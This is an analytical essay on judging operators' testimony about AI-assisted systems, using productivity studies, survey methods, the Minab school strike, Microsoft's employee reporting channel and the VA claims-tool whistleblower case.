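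The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also gave other suppliers a reason not to ask how the military uses their models. The supply-chain designation came after Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, so the alleged question about Caracas was not its only cause. By June 2026 a federal judge in California had blocked the Pentagon's effort to cut ties with the company, while an appeals court in Washington had declined to suspend the blacklisting during the case. OpenAI, Google and xAI had already agreed to let military users work without many of the ordinary safeguards. A supplier in that market risks losing a contract if it asks how an army used its model, and if it doesn't ask, it can truthfully report that it has no evidence of a breach.

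## How much an operator's account proves

When a supplier cannot see how a customer uses its product and the customer keeps its records private, an operator's account may be the only evidence outsiders get. How much to believe it depends on both the witness and the kind of claim.

Operators are good witnesses to what they did, what their managers told them and how much time they had. They are much less reliable on how often the system is wrong, why it goes wrong, what people in other units do, and whether it helps overall. To know whether the system improved on the old procedure, for instance, someone would have to handle similar cases with each.

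### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, ran an experiment that separates these kinds of knowledge unusually well. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers to work on large software projects on which they had an average of five years' experience. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI use on each task.

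The programmers took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were also wrong, with economists predicting savings of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

The 19% figure comes from times the programmers reported themselves. Becker and colleagues checked these reports against screen recordings and, on the same tasks, found a slowdown of 24% from the reports and 25% from the recordings. So the programmers knew roughly how long their work had taken. They misjudged how long it would have taken without AI, which nobody can observe because each task happens only once. For the same reason, a caseworker who says "I spend two minutes on each file" deserves more trust than one who says "the tool saves me an hour a day".

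The result applies to early-2025 tools and to experts working on code they knew well. METR tried to update it with newer tools from August 2025, but many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. In February, METR (2026) reported on 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, task times fell by an estimated 18% for programmers who had taken part in the original trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, since the 95% intervals run from a 38% fall to a 9% rise for the original programmers and from a 15% fall to a 9% rise for the new recruits.

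METR considers these data unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Self-reports have become much more enthusiastic. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI and to produce 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

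Logs do not remove the difficulty. METR (2026) also analysed 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with a coding agent, and estimated that they finished the tasks about 1.5 to 13 times faster than without it. The transcripts provided evidence of how long people actually spent, but an AI model had to guess how long the work would have taken without help.

A controlled comparison is more informative than an operator's account. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave all participants the same job, speeding up a program that trains an AI model, and randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot measures only the newer model's gain over the older one.

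### Self-reports beside logs

Researchers who study phone use have compared many more people's estimates with their logs. *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* cites a meta-analysis in which fewer than 10% of screen-time reports came within 5% of the logged time. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) allowed a looser margin of 25% and found that about 60% of TikTok users gave a range that fitted their logged time. Almost all the others overestimated it.

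People err in both directions, which makes their errors harder to correct for. A systematic review cited in *Problematic Smartphone Usage in Singaporean University Students* found that similar proportions of studies showed over-reporting and under-reporting.

People also struggle to say what they use a tool for. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared chat histories donated by 52 people with the donors' own impressions of their use. Only 12 donors correctly named their most frequent kind of use, and donors underestimated how often they asked the AI to make personal judgements for them.

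Evidence from the workplace is less direct. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) draws on two years of logs from 800 software developers and a survey of 62 other professionals. In the logs, developers who used AI wrote and deleted far more code than those who did not, and switched between tasks more often. In the survey, 82.3% said AI had made them more productive, but most noticed little other change. Because the survey respondents were not the developers in the logs, the comparison cannot show that any one respondent was wrong.

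Errors of this size matter less for judging whether human review was nominal than for measuring productivity. An officer who remembers spending 20 seconds on each name from Lavender may have spent 10 or 40, but even 40 seconds is too short to study the intelligence behind a name. The errors matter more when the dispute is over a small difference, such as whether a nurse's calls average 14 minutes or 16.

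### Weaknesses and their remedies

Selection affects almost every collection of testimony. People with a grievance may be more eager to talk, while those with the most to lose stay silent. Even in METR's harmless survey, only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. The best remedy is to draw names at random from a staff list and report how many refused. An inquiry with access to the list can do this. A journalist usually can't, but can still look for operators who have no complaint and publish what they say.

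A motive to mislead, such as revenge or a pay dispute, matters most if the witness would have told the same story whether or not it was true. Admissions are therefore valuable. An officer who says he approved targets without studying them incriminates himself, and someone seeking revenge would be unlikely to invent that. Interviewers can also ask for details that a record could disprove, such as the date of a meeting or the name of a queue.

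Employers have motives too, and they decide how to ask their staff about AI. Anthropic cited an internal survey when it argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the survey weak evidence for it. The sample was small, the framing was a problem and the questions were coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

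The wording of a question can unintentionally hide harm. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on coding assistants, gives the example of asking people whether they agree that AI has improved their productivity. Someone who disagrees may mean that it made no difference or that it made things worse. A neutral question with answers from "much worse" to "much better" separates the two.

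An operator's account can become less accurate as memory fades. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compared the reports of 495 adolescents with data from a tracking app, which recorded an average of 1.64 hours of social media use. The adolescents reported an average of 1.63 hours when asked about the tracking period just after it ended, but 1.44 hours when asked about the past year. Matching averages can hide individual errors, but the result supports asking soon and about a definite period. An interviewer should ask a caseworker about last Tuesday's shift rather than a typical day, and should ask for any notes or messages from that shift.

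How much anonymity weakens an account depends on who knows the witness's name. If a reporter has checked a source's identity and job, readers can rely on that check even though they cannot repeat it. An account that nobody has traced to a real employee is much weaker evidence. Reporters can help by publishing the source's role, unit and dates of service where this is safe, and by explaining how they confirmed them. A second newsroom or an inquiry can also meet the source in confidence. Otherwise, readers may count the same person twice when unnamed witnesses appear in several reports.

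Witnesses may also depend on a shared source. If five colleagues sincerely repeat what a sixth told them, a newspaper can appear to have six witnesses. The interviewer should ask how each person knows each thing they report, and count as witnesses to it only those who saw or did it themselves. Even direct witnesses are not fully independent if they have compared stories, read the same article or reached the interviewer through the same campaign group.

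### Six accounts or one

Bayes' rule shows how much independence matters. Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 0.2 probability that human review in some unit is nominal. That is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Each new account multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of hearing that account if review is nominal, divided by the probability of hearing it if review is genuine:

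new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose six operators describe nominal review, and each account is three times as likely if they are right as if they are wrong. If the accounts are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is 3⁶, or 729, which raises the odds from 0.25 to about 182 and the probability to 0.99. If all six came through one channel and their combined ratio is only 5, the odds rise to 1.25 and the probability to 0.56.

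| Evidence | Combined ratio | Probability that review is nominal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.20 |
| One account | 3 | 0.43 |
| Six accounts through one channel | 5 | 0.56 |
| Two separate channels, each with a ratio of 5 | 25 | 0.86 |
| Six independent accounts | 729 | 0.99 |

A second channel therefore adds far more evidence than a seventh witness from the same channel. A sceptical outsider who started at a probability of 0.05 would reach 0.97 after six independent accounts, but only 0.21 after six from one channel.

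The ratios are judgements, and the way a reporter finds witnesses can change them. A unit of 1,000 reviewers, nearly all careful, might still include ten who would call the work a rubber stamp because they are careless themselves or dislike their manager. A determined reporter could find six of the ten. Six such accounts would then be almost as likely in a careful unit as in a careless one, so their combined ratio would be close to 1. Reporters can reduce this doubt by disclosing how many people they approached and how many disagreed.

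### Whether it happens and how often

The six people in that example might all be describing their own work truthfully. One reliable witness can establish that a practice exists, but estimating how common it is requires a sample.

Suppose an inquiry picks 30 operators at random from a large workforce, and none reports approving cases without reading them. If 10% of all operators did this, the chance of picking 30 who did not would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The 95% upper bound on the share of operators who do this is therefore just under 10%. When no one reports the behavior, dividing 3 by the number of people asked approximates this bound.

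So even if 30 operators all deny skipping the reading, nearly one operator in ten could still be skipping it. If half of those who skip it would deny it, the upper bound rises to about 19%. If six of the 30 instead said that they skipped it, the best estimate would be 20%, with a 95% interval from roughly 8% to 39%. You couldn't make such an estimate from six people who volunteered their accounts to a newspaper.

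An operator's own team is a poor guide to the rest of an organisation. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use*, Verì (2026) analysed 98 interviews from eleven teams at one software organisation. In the ten teams that answered the same questions, the share who reported frequent AI use ranged from one person in five to five in seven. The teams were small, so chance could explain much of this range, and Verì does not treat the figures as estimates for the whole organisation.

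It also matters whether a figure counts people or cases. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) studied people paid to answer surveys and do other research tasks on the platform Prolific. It matched the histories of 408 weekly ChatGPT users with 712,930 submissions they had made. By this measure, 68.4% of these users had used ChatGPT on at least one submission, but it had helped with only 1% of submissions. The top 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

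A worker can be right that most colleagues have approved cases without reading them, while a manager is also right that this affects very little of the work. An investigation of nominal review needs both the share of operators who do this and the share of cases affected, because a few operators on a busy queue could account for most of the unread cases.

### Use that staff conceal

Counting is even harder when operators have a reason to hide what they do. Many employees use AI tools their employer has not approved, a practice often called "shadow AI". This use does not appear in a register of the employer's systems, even if a caseworker pastes a client's file into a public chatbot every day.

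Recent surveys suggest that the practice is common, but they measure different things:

- In a survey by the software company PagerDuty, 66% of office professionals had used AI tools that they thought their employer did not permit, according to TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'*.
- The computer maker Lenovo surveyed 6,000 employees of large organisations, and HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* reports that up to a third used AI without oversight from their IT department.
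- A May 2026 survey of 1,020 employees found that 76% had used AI tools they obtained for themselves, according to HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*.

Only the PagerDuty figure concerns people who believed they were breaking a rule. The 76% must include many who were not, because 52% of the employees in that survey said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free public ones. PagerDuty and Lenovo also sell technology to employers, so they benefit when employers worry about how staff use AI.

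Staff have reason not to report unapproved AI use. Fortune (2026) reported that 78% of executives wanted to discipline people for it, although only 21% of workers had ever received a warning about AI policy and 34% did not know which tools their employer had approved. Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* reported that about 14% of employees used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to. Verì's study asked 65 people the same standard questions, and 59 of them knew of no AI policy or were unclear about its details. People cannot report breaking a rule they don't know about, so a survey should ask which tools they use and for what, without mentioning the rules.

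Randomised response, a method S. L. Warner proposed in 1965, can be used with people who do know the rule and fear the consequences. Each person privately spins a spinner that lands with probability *p* on "I have used an unapproved AI tool on a case" and otherwise on "I have never used an unapproved AI tool on a case". The person answers only "yes" or "no", and the interviewer never learns which statement the answer was about.

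If π is the true share of people who have used such a tool, the expected share of "yes" answers, λ, is:

λ = *p*π + (1 − *p*)(1 − π)

Rearranging this gives the estimate, for any *p* other than 0.5:

π = (λ − (1 − *p*)) / (2*p* − 1)

With *p* at 0.75 and 40% "yes" answers, π is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.50, or 30%. Someone who says "yes" then has a 56% chance of having used an unapproved tool, and someone who says "no" has a 12.5% chance. A manager who saw every answer might suspect particular people but couldn't prove from the answers that any of them had used one.

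The protection makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error around the 30% is about 6 percentage points, compared with 3 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. With 40 respondents it is about 30 points, so the method is useless in a small office. It also fails if people distrust the spinner and say "no" whatever it shows.

A list experiment is easier to explain. One randomly chosen group sees three harmless statements, and another sees the same three plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many are true of them. If the first group averages 1.2 and the second averages 1.5, about 30% of people have done the sensitive thing.

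Sehgal and colleagues tested whether a version of the list experiment would bring out more admissions among Prolific workers. Asked directly, 11.3% said they had used AI to help complete a study. The list experiment put the share at 14.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. Both figures are far below the 68.4% found in the chat histories. Those histories came only from weekly ChatGPT users, but about 63% of the survey sample also used ChatGPT weekly. If they resembled the people who donated their histories, at least 43% of the whole sample had used AI to help complete a study.

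Fear seems unlikely to explain most of that gap, since hiding individual answers made so little difference. Some people had probably forgotten one quick question to ChatGPT among hundreds of studies, or did not think it counted. The histories may also overstate how many people used ChatGPT. The donors averaged about 1,750 submissions each, and an AI model classified each submission as done with or without ChatGPT's help. If it wrongly flagged one in 2,000 as assisted, a donor with that many submissions who had never used ChatGPT on a study would still have a better than even chance of being counted as a user. Such rare errors would affect the 1% figure for submissions much less.

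### A ladder of corroboration

An account gains strength as independent evidence accumulates. The ladder below starts with the weakest support.

| Support | Example | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| One unnamed source | The claim that people reviewed 70% of Just Walk Out sales | Who the source is and how they know |
| One named witness with a known job | Isabella Plunkett on moderating for Facebook | Her memory and motives, and whether others did the same |
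| Several direct witnesses found through separate channels | The Israeli army's wide use of Lavender | How common any particular shortcut was |
| Testimony and internal documents | The Israeli military's data on Microsoft's servers | Whether the documents describe plans or practice |
| Testimony and system logs | Cigna's denials at an average of 1.2 seconds each | How many of the decisions were wrong |
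| Testimony, logs and outcomes for the same decisions | The Allegheny studies come closest, though their interviews and records cover different years | Whether the finding applies elsewhere |

As the Microsoft case showed, the ladder is for ranking claims rather than witnesses. Its order is only a rough guide. One witness who produces an authentic instruction to skip checks may be more convincing than a dozen who remember hearing about such an instruction.

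### When the deployer holds all the records

The deployer usually owns the logs, internal documents and outcome data that could support an operator's account. If nobody may believe an operator without them, the organisation under suspicion can defeat any accusation by refusing to release them, and it has a reason not to keep such records at all. Uncorroborated accounts still call for caution, because some are false and a published accusation can do lasting damage to people who cannot disprove it without revealing secrets.

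A lack of corroboration counts against an account only if a true account would probably have been corroborated. If an army never publishes its review times, there will be no published figures whether review takes 20 seconds or 30 minutes. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the lack of figures should not change the weight given to the account.

A refusal to publish can strengthen an operator's account. Suppose a company would publish its review times in 50% of cases if they showed careful work, but in only 10% if they did not. Its silence is then 1.8 times likelier if review is nominal, which raises the probability that review is nominal from the earlier 0.56 to 0.69. For an army that would publish in 5% of cases if review were careful and 1% if not, the probability rises only to 0.57. Secrecy therefore supports the account when an organisation could easily have been open, but hardly at all when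 it keeps everything secret.

An outside assessor can sometimes see the records without publishing them. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the assessors access to confidential evidence on how much AI was speeding up its research, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which ones depended on redacted material. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, but they don't have to rely on Anthropic alone.

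The amount of proof required should also depend on the action proposed. A probability of 0.56 is far too low to justify dismissing a manager or declaring a programme unlawful, but it is high enough to justify an auditor's request for a month of timestamps. The deployer could supply these with little effort, and they could settle the matter either way.

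## Where warnings go inside an organisation

Operators sometimes know about an error years before an auditor asks for the records. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) cites a US official who said that one analyst had identified the building as a school as much as seven years earlier. The people who developed targets apparently never learned of this.

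Counts of the dead in the Iran school strike differ. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, has identified 157 people, including 123 children, and puts the toll between 157 and 168. Iranian officials say the strike killed more than 175 children and teachers (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). CNN cites Iranian state media as saying that 168 children and 14 adults died, while the Associated Press gives state media's 168 as the total. Airwars' minimum of 157 is the firmest number because the group can name each person.

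### From the analyst's note to the strike

The school building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* describes satellite images that show a wall between the school and the base from 2015, separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. The school also had a website, so people could identify it without secret intelligence.

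The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, says the analyst flagged the changes in 2019 in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, so this part of the story concerns ordinary record-keeping rather than AI. MIDB's automated replacement, MARS, is years late.

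Each target has an identification number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that the agency responsible for the school's entry was probably either the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the database, or the intelligence staff of US Central Command, which ran the campaign. The same person said the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the analysts.

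More warnings came just before the war. CNN reported in July that senior officers had received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", as Common Dreams quotes it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the platform staff use to develop targets. Commanders approved the strikes anyway. Two of CNN's sources gave "expediency" as the reason, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

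Citing CNN, China's state news agency, Xinhua, also reported that Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers to supply targets quickly (袁, 2026, *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*). Analysts therefore first updated entries for mobile, high-priority targets, such as missile launchers and aircraft, and many lower-priority entries were still out of date when the war began.

The analyst's note was about one building but never reached the people choosing targets. The alerts did reach them, but CNN's sources described warnings about the age of the intelligence, not about a school. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine asked why the analyst's concerns "were ignored" (Kaine, 2026). They may instead have been lost, which would call for a better way to pass warnings on rather than for someone with a duty to answer them. Kaine also asked what procedures analysts have for reporting a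 concern about a target, and what review follows.

Information also stalled after the strike. Cohen reports that the military finished the first two stages of its damage assessment within a week, but by early July it had not ordered the third, in which DIA analysts usually study all the available imagery and intelligence. Central Command had also given only a handful of officers access to the inquiry's interviews, although the contents might have helped commanders who were still launching strikes.

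A US official told CNN that the inquiry was meant to replace the third stage and had to be independent of any agency with a role in the strike. The need for independence is a good reason to keep the DIA from investigating itself, but not to keep the lessons from people choosing the next targets.

### What the public record supports

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The building was a school, visibly separate from the base | Satellite images, the school's website and the identified victims |
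| A US missile hit it | Experts' analysis of video and missile fragments; officials' accounts of a preliminary US inquiry |
| An analyst recorded the change years earlier | Unnamed officials, through the Associated Press and the Los Angeles Times |
| Commanders bypassed alerts about old intelligence | Three unnamed sources who spoke to CNN |
| They did so for "expediency" | Two of those sources |
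| Compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI contributed | Officials familiar with the unpublished inquiry, through Bloomberg |

The first two claims are well established, although the US government has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump said in June that he did not think the US had done it, and in July that a mistake was possible.

The other four come from people inside the government. Their accounts embarrass the government, but the newsrooms may share sources, and some sources may want to shift the blame. A DIA official has reason to stress the commanders' haste, and an officer at Central Command has reason to stress the DIA's old data. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Central Command officers had created the strike coordinates from outdated DIA data, which fits either version.

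The inquiry's report could settle much of this, but the Pentagon has been slow to release it. Investigators submitted findings to Central Command in April, according to Cohen. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reports that the command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end". In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The Pentagon still had not released it by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). By contrast, after a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in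 less than a month.

### Was AI to blame?

After the deadly school strike in Iran, suspicion fell on AI early because the military was using Palantir's Maven system, which included Anthropic's Claude, to suggest and rank targets. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Semafor, 2026), Albergotti reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the humans who gather intelligence and build target lists. They said the compound was probably on a list that the US had compiled over decades, and that analysts either missed the public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

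That was in March, and in September Bloomberg published an account of the inquiry's findings that gave technology a larger role. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, summarises that account as a chain of failures: old intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

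These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because software can work as designed and still help cause a disaster. If Maven imported the label "military" from the DIA's database and ranked the building accordingly, the original error was human, but the system made a strike more likely. Just Security's legal analysis, *When Intelligence Fails*, warns that this could have given an old label "a false aura of analytical confidence". It also notes that officials considered an AI error unlikely. In May, it was still unclear whether AI had played any part in the strike, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

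AI may have mattered more by speeding up the work. Cooper said in March that AI tools could cut work that took hours or even days to seconds. Commanders could have used the time saved to check old entries, but CNN's sources describe the opposite. Maven's logs should show when staff opened the school's entry, what label they saw and how long they looked at it. Palantir's assurance is hard to weigh without knowing whether the company has seen those logs, especially since Anthropic's chief executive has said his company had no such access.

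The order of the checks may also have been wrong. According to Albergotti, human reviewers normally look over targets in the last day or two before a strike and send anything odd for automated comparison with older satellite images, so a site gets the automated check only if a person already suspects a change. The military could instead run the comparison on every fixed target and have people examine the results. Analysts would have to dismiss many harmless changes, such as new roofs, but the comparison would cover sites that people had stopped checking.

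### Making a warning count

The analyst's note was in the wrong place. If the tool had attached it to the target's identification number, everyone who later opened the entry could have seen it. Where one number covers a whole compound, the warning would also need to specify the building. Building this would take time because the Los Angeles Times found that at least two intelligence databases had never been connected to the target database. Some warnings would be mistaken, and somebody would have to clear them.

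Specific flags would make general alerts more useful. In an invented list of 1,000 fixed targets, the intelligence on 600 is old, and ten of those 600 have become schools or clinics. An alert about age would appear 600 times, and only one in 60 would point to a real error. If analysts had left correct notes on eight of the ten sites and mistaken notes on 40 others, one note in six would be right. At an hour per site, checking those 48 sites would take 48 hours, compared with 600 hours for every old entry. It would miss two of the ten, so the remaining old entries would still need checking afterwards.

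The alerts about age failed because a commander could approve a target whether or not they had read them. US doctrine includes target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, but The Decoder reports that it is optional and that it is unclear whether Central Command used it for these targets. The software could block approval until a named officer had opened the alert and either ordered a check or accepted the risk.

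Hospitals have tested similar designs on doctors who prescribe dangerous combinations of drugs. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found in a 2006 review that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Brian Strom and colleagues published two randomised trials in 2010. In one, an alert that demanded a response worked no better than an ordinary one: doctors dropped the order 25% of the time with the first and 28% with the second. In the other, an alert that almost completely blocked the order increased the share of doctors who dropped it from 14% to 57%. But the researchers stopped that trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

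A forced click is therefore probably too weak, and a hard block can do harm. In targeting, one compromise is to block strikes only on fixed sites with old intelligence, until someone has checked the target. A missile launcher may be gone in an hour, but a building will still be there after the check. Cooper, who testified in May that the Minab site was an active cruise missile base, might object that a delay could have left those missiles usable. That objection is fair if the check starts on the first morning of a war, but it is weaker for a target that the US may have had on its lists for decades, because analysts could have checked it long before.

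Commanders could also dismiss the alerts without giving a reason, as far as the published accounts show. A system could require a short written explanation, stored under the officer's name. In a 2016 trial in 47 American primary care practices, Daniella Meeker and colleagues asked some doctors to justify unnecessary antibiotics in a note in the patient's record. Those doctors' rate of inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2%. The control group's rate also fell, from 24.1% to 13.1%, so the requirement itself accounted for about seven percentage points of the drop.

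Writing a one-sentence reason takes less than a minute, but doing it for 600 alerts could take up to ten hours, and tired officers would start pasting in stock phrases. Someone also has to read the reasons. In Allegheny County, some child welfare supervisors gave up commenting when the replies mostly defended the score.

Logged reasons would also make it easier to hold someone responsible. Just Security considers a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law more realistic than a war crime charge, but prosecutors would have to tie the failure to a particular person. Officers who know they could be held responsible may check more carefully, or they may write reasons mainly to protect themselves.

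The alerts went to people who needed the targets. A commander under pressure to supply a target list has a reason to ignore warnings, and the people those warnings would protect are strangers in another country. The alerts should also go to someone with no stake in the strike and enough authority to pause it. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence might have been suitable, but Hegseth had cut it heavily, and its work on updating lists of protected sites had stopped, according to Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there.

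A second reviewer helps only if they have different information from the first. Military lawyers already review US targets, but Just Security notes that a lawyer who relied on the DIA's label would not have found the error. If two independent reviewers each catch 70% of errors, together they catch 91%. If both read the same wrong label, the second may add nothing. Two independent reviewers also stop more valid strikes than one would. If each wrongly holds 5% of them, together they hold almost 10%. Adding a reviewer also means that more people have to know secret plans, and each reviewer might assume that the other had checked carefully.

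### Microsoft's channel for its own staff

Companies have the same difficulty getting a warning to someone who will act on it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees about a new channel called Trusted Technology Review in November 2025, after the company had confirmed parts of the reporting on Unit 8200. GeekWire published his message in full.

The channel is a section of Microsoft's Integrity Portal, where employees could already report workplace misconduct, security problems, and legal or ethical concerns. The channel covers practices that an employee believes may violate the company's policies on developing and deploying technology. Employees can report anonymously, and the company's standard non-retaliation policy applies.

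An engineer who learns that a customer is storing intercepted phone calls now has an obvious place to report it, so the warning is less likely to be recorded in the wrong place. The improvement may be modest, since the portal already accepted ethical concerns. Reports about technology could still be overlooked among complaints about managers if the same people handle both.

Smith promised Microsoft would follow up on reports. In his message, he did not explain who would read them, whether a report could pause a contract, or whether anyone had to give a reason for dismissing one. He announced stronger human rights checks before contracts at the same time, but did not say the checks would use the reports. He also did not commit to publishing how many reports Microsoft received or what changed as a result. A total alone would be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean either little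 misuse or little trust in the portal. The share of reports that led to an investigation, and the changes that followed, would be more informative.

The promise of anonymity is also weaker for the people who know most. If only four engineers work with a military customer, a detailed report narrows the possible authors to four. A vague report protects its author better but gives investigators less to check. Limiting reports to policy violations is another weakness, because an employee may worry about a use that the company's policies allow.

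None of this reaches the customer's operators. Most of the people who knew how Unit 8200 used its archive of calls were its own officers, but Smith addressed his message to Microsoft's employees. Even if the portal accepted a report from an Israeli officer, Microsoft could not protect him from his commanders, because it does not employ him. He might also commit a crime by passing on military secrets. His concern would probably be about an arrest or an air strike, which Microsoft has no power to review.

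A supplier's portal would not have helped the analyst who flagged the school in Minab either, because the error was in a government database that only the government could correct. A supplier could require by contract that the customer give its operators their own channel and report how often they use it, but an army might refuse and buy from a competitor.

Suppliers have more influence over the software. Palantir builds the screens that officers use to plan strikes, and it could add flags that stay with a target, a block on old entries and a box for the reason. The customer's staff would then get the warning even if the supplier never heard about it. But the customer would probably insist on being able to switch these features off, as police departments can with the safeguards in Axon's report-writing software.

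## Who is protected for speaking

On 22 September 2026 a US appeals court revived the case of a government data scientist who had warned that an AI tool was delaying veterans' benefits. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had withdrawn the tool by July 2021, and it removed him on 7 July. He relied on a statute, which he can ask a court to enforce, whereas Microsoft's promise not to retaliate against staff is a company policy.

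### The claims tool at Veterans Affairs

Veterans who claim disability benefits describe their conditions in their own words, such as "ringing in my ears", and the VA has to assign each condition an official category. The Claims Attributes Application Programming Interface (CAAPI) used a machine-learning classifier to assign the categories. Before the VA introduced it, 98.2% of attempts to automate this step failed, according to Federal News Network. A VA technology official said doing it by hand added five days to a claim.

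The General Services Administration (GSA) credits what appears to be the same tool with processing 400,000 claims and saving $1.5 million in labour. *VA using machine learning to deliver Veterans benefits faster*, from the Presidential Innovation Fellows, gives the same figures and adds that the VA was extending the technology to new products.

Babatunde Oguntade joined the VA in October 2020 through that fellowship, which places technical experts in federal agencies. *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026) quotes the court's account of what followed. Oguntade tested CAAPI, found that it "was giving wrong predictions", and told his supervisor in March 2021 that its claimed gains "were not tethered to the truth". He then analysed 716,000 claims and found that the tool slowed them by five days on average, and complicated ones by nine weeks.

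In *Developing a Data-Driven Roadmap*, a post on a government website, Oguntade (2021) published averages for claims that the VA received and closed between January 2020 and January 2021:

| Average per claim | Entered by the AI tool | Entered by other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Time to enter the claim in the VA's system | 3.59 days | 3.77 days |
| Conditions listed | 9 | 11 |
| Offices that worked on the claim | 3 | 2 |
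| Time from receipt to decision | 88.2 days | 83 days |

The tool saved about four hours at the first step, but the claims it entered took about five days longer overall. The VA's figures on automation could therefore be accurate even if veterans waited longer. With this many claims, chance is very unlikely to explain the five-day difference. But nobody assigned claims to the two methods at random, so the groups may have differed in ways the table does not show. Claims in the AI group listed fewer conditions, which should have made them quicker, so that difference strengthens Oguntade's case.

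The post was much milder than his internal warnings. It attributed the delay to "possible operational inefficiencies", left out the nine-week figure, and suggested that the next version might be faster. Santiago reports that the VA approved the post and that it appeared in April 2021, although the website dates it 14 June.

The VA then deployed a new version "without any modification to the classifier that underpins the API". Oguntade complained to the chief technology officer in May. The VA later withdrew the tool because its model "likely does not reduce Veteran benefit decision wait times". The day before the withdrawal, the chief technology officer recommended ending the contract of Oguntade, whose performance rating was "Fully Successful".

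That sequence looks suspicious, but in *Oguntade v. MSPB* the Federal Circuit decided only that Oguntade's allegations were detailed enough for the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) to hear his case. It did not find that the VA had retaliated. The Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, had dismissed his without considering the evidence. Oguntade still has to prove that he made a protected disclosure and that it contributed to his removal. If he does, the VA can win by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have removed him anyway.

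Oguntade studied the tool's results but was not an operator. The operators were the claims processors who worked with its output. A processor might have noticed wrong categories every day without knowing that they added five days to the average claim. VA staff still report such problems. In July 2026, Representative Nikki Budzinski said that some employees had reported incorrect information from claims technology (Robles, 2026, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*).

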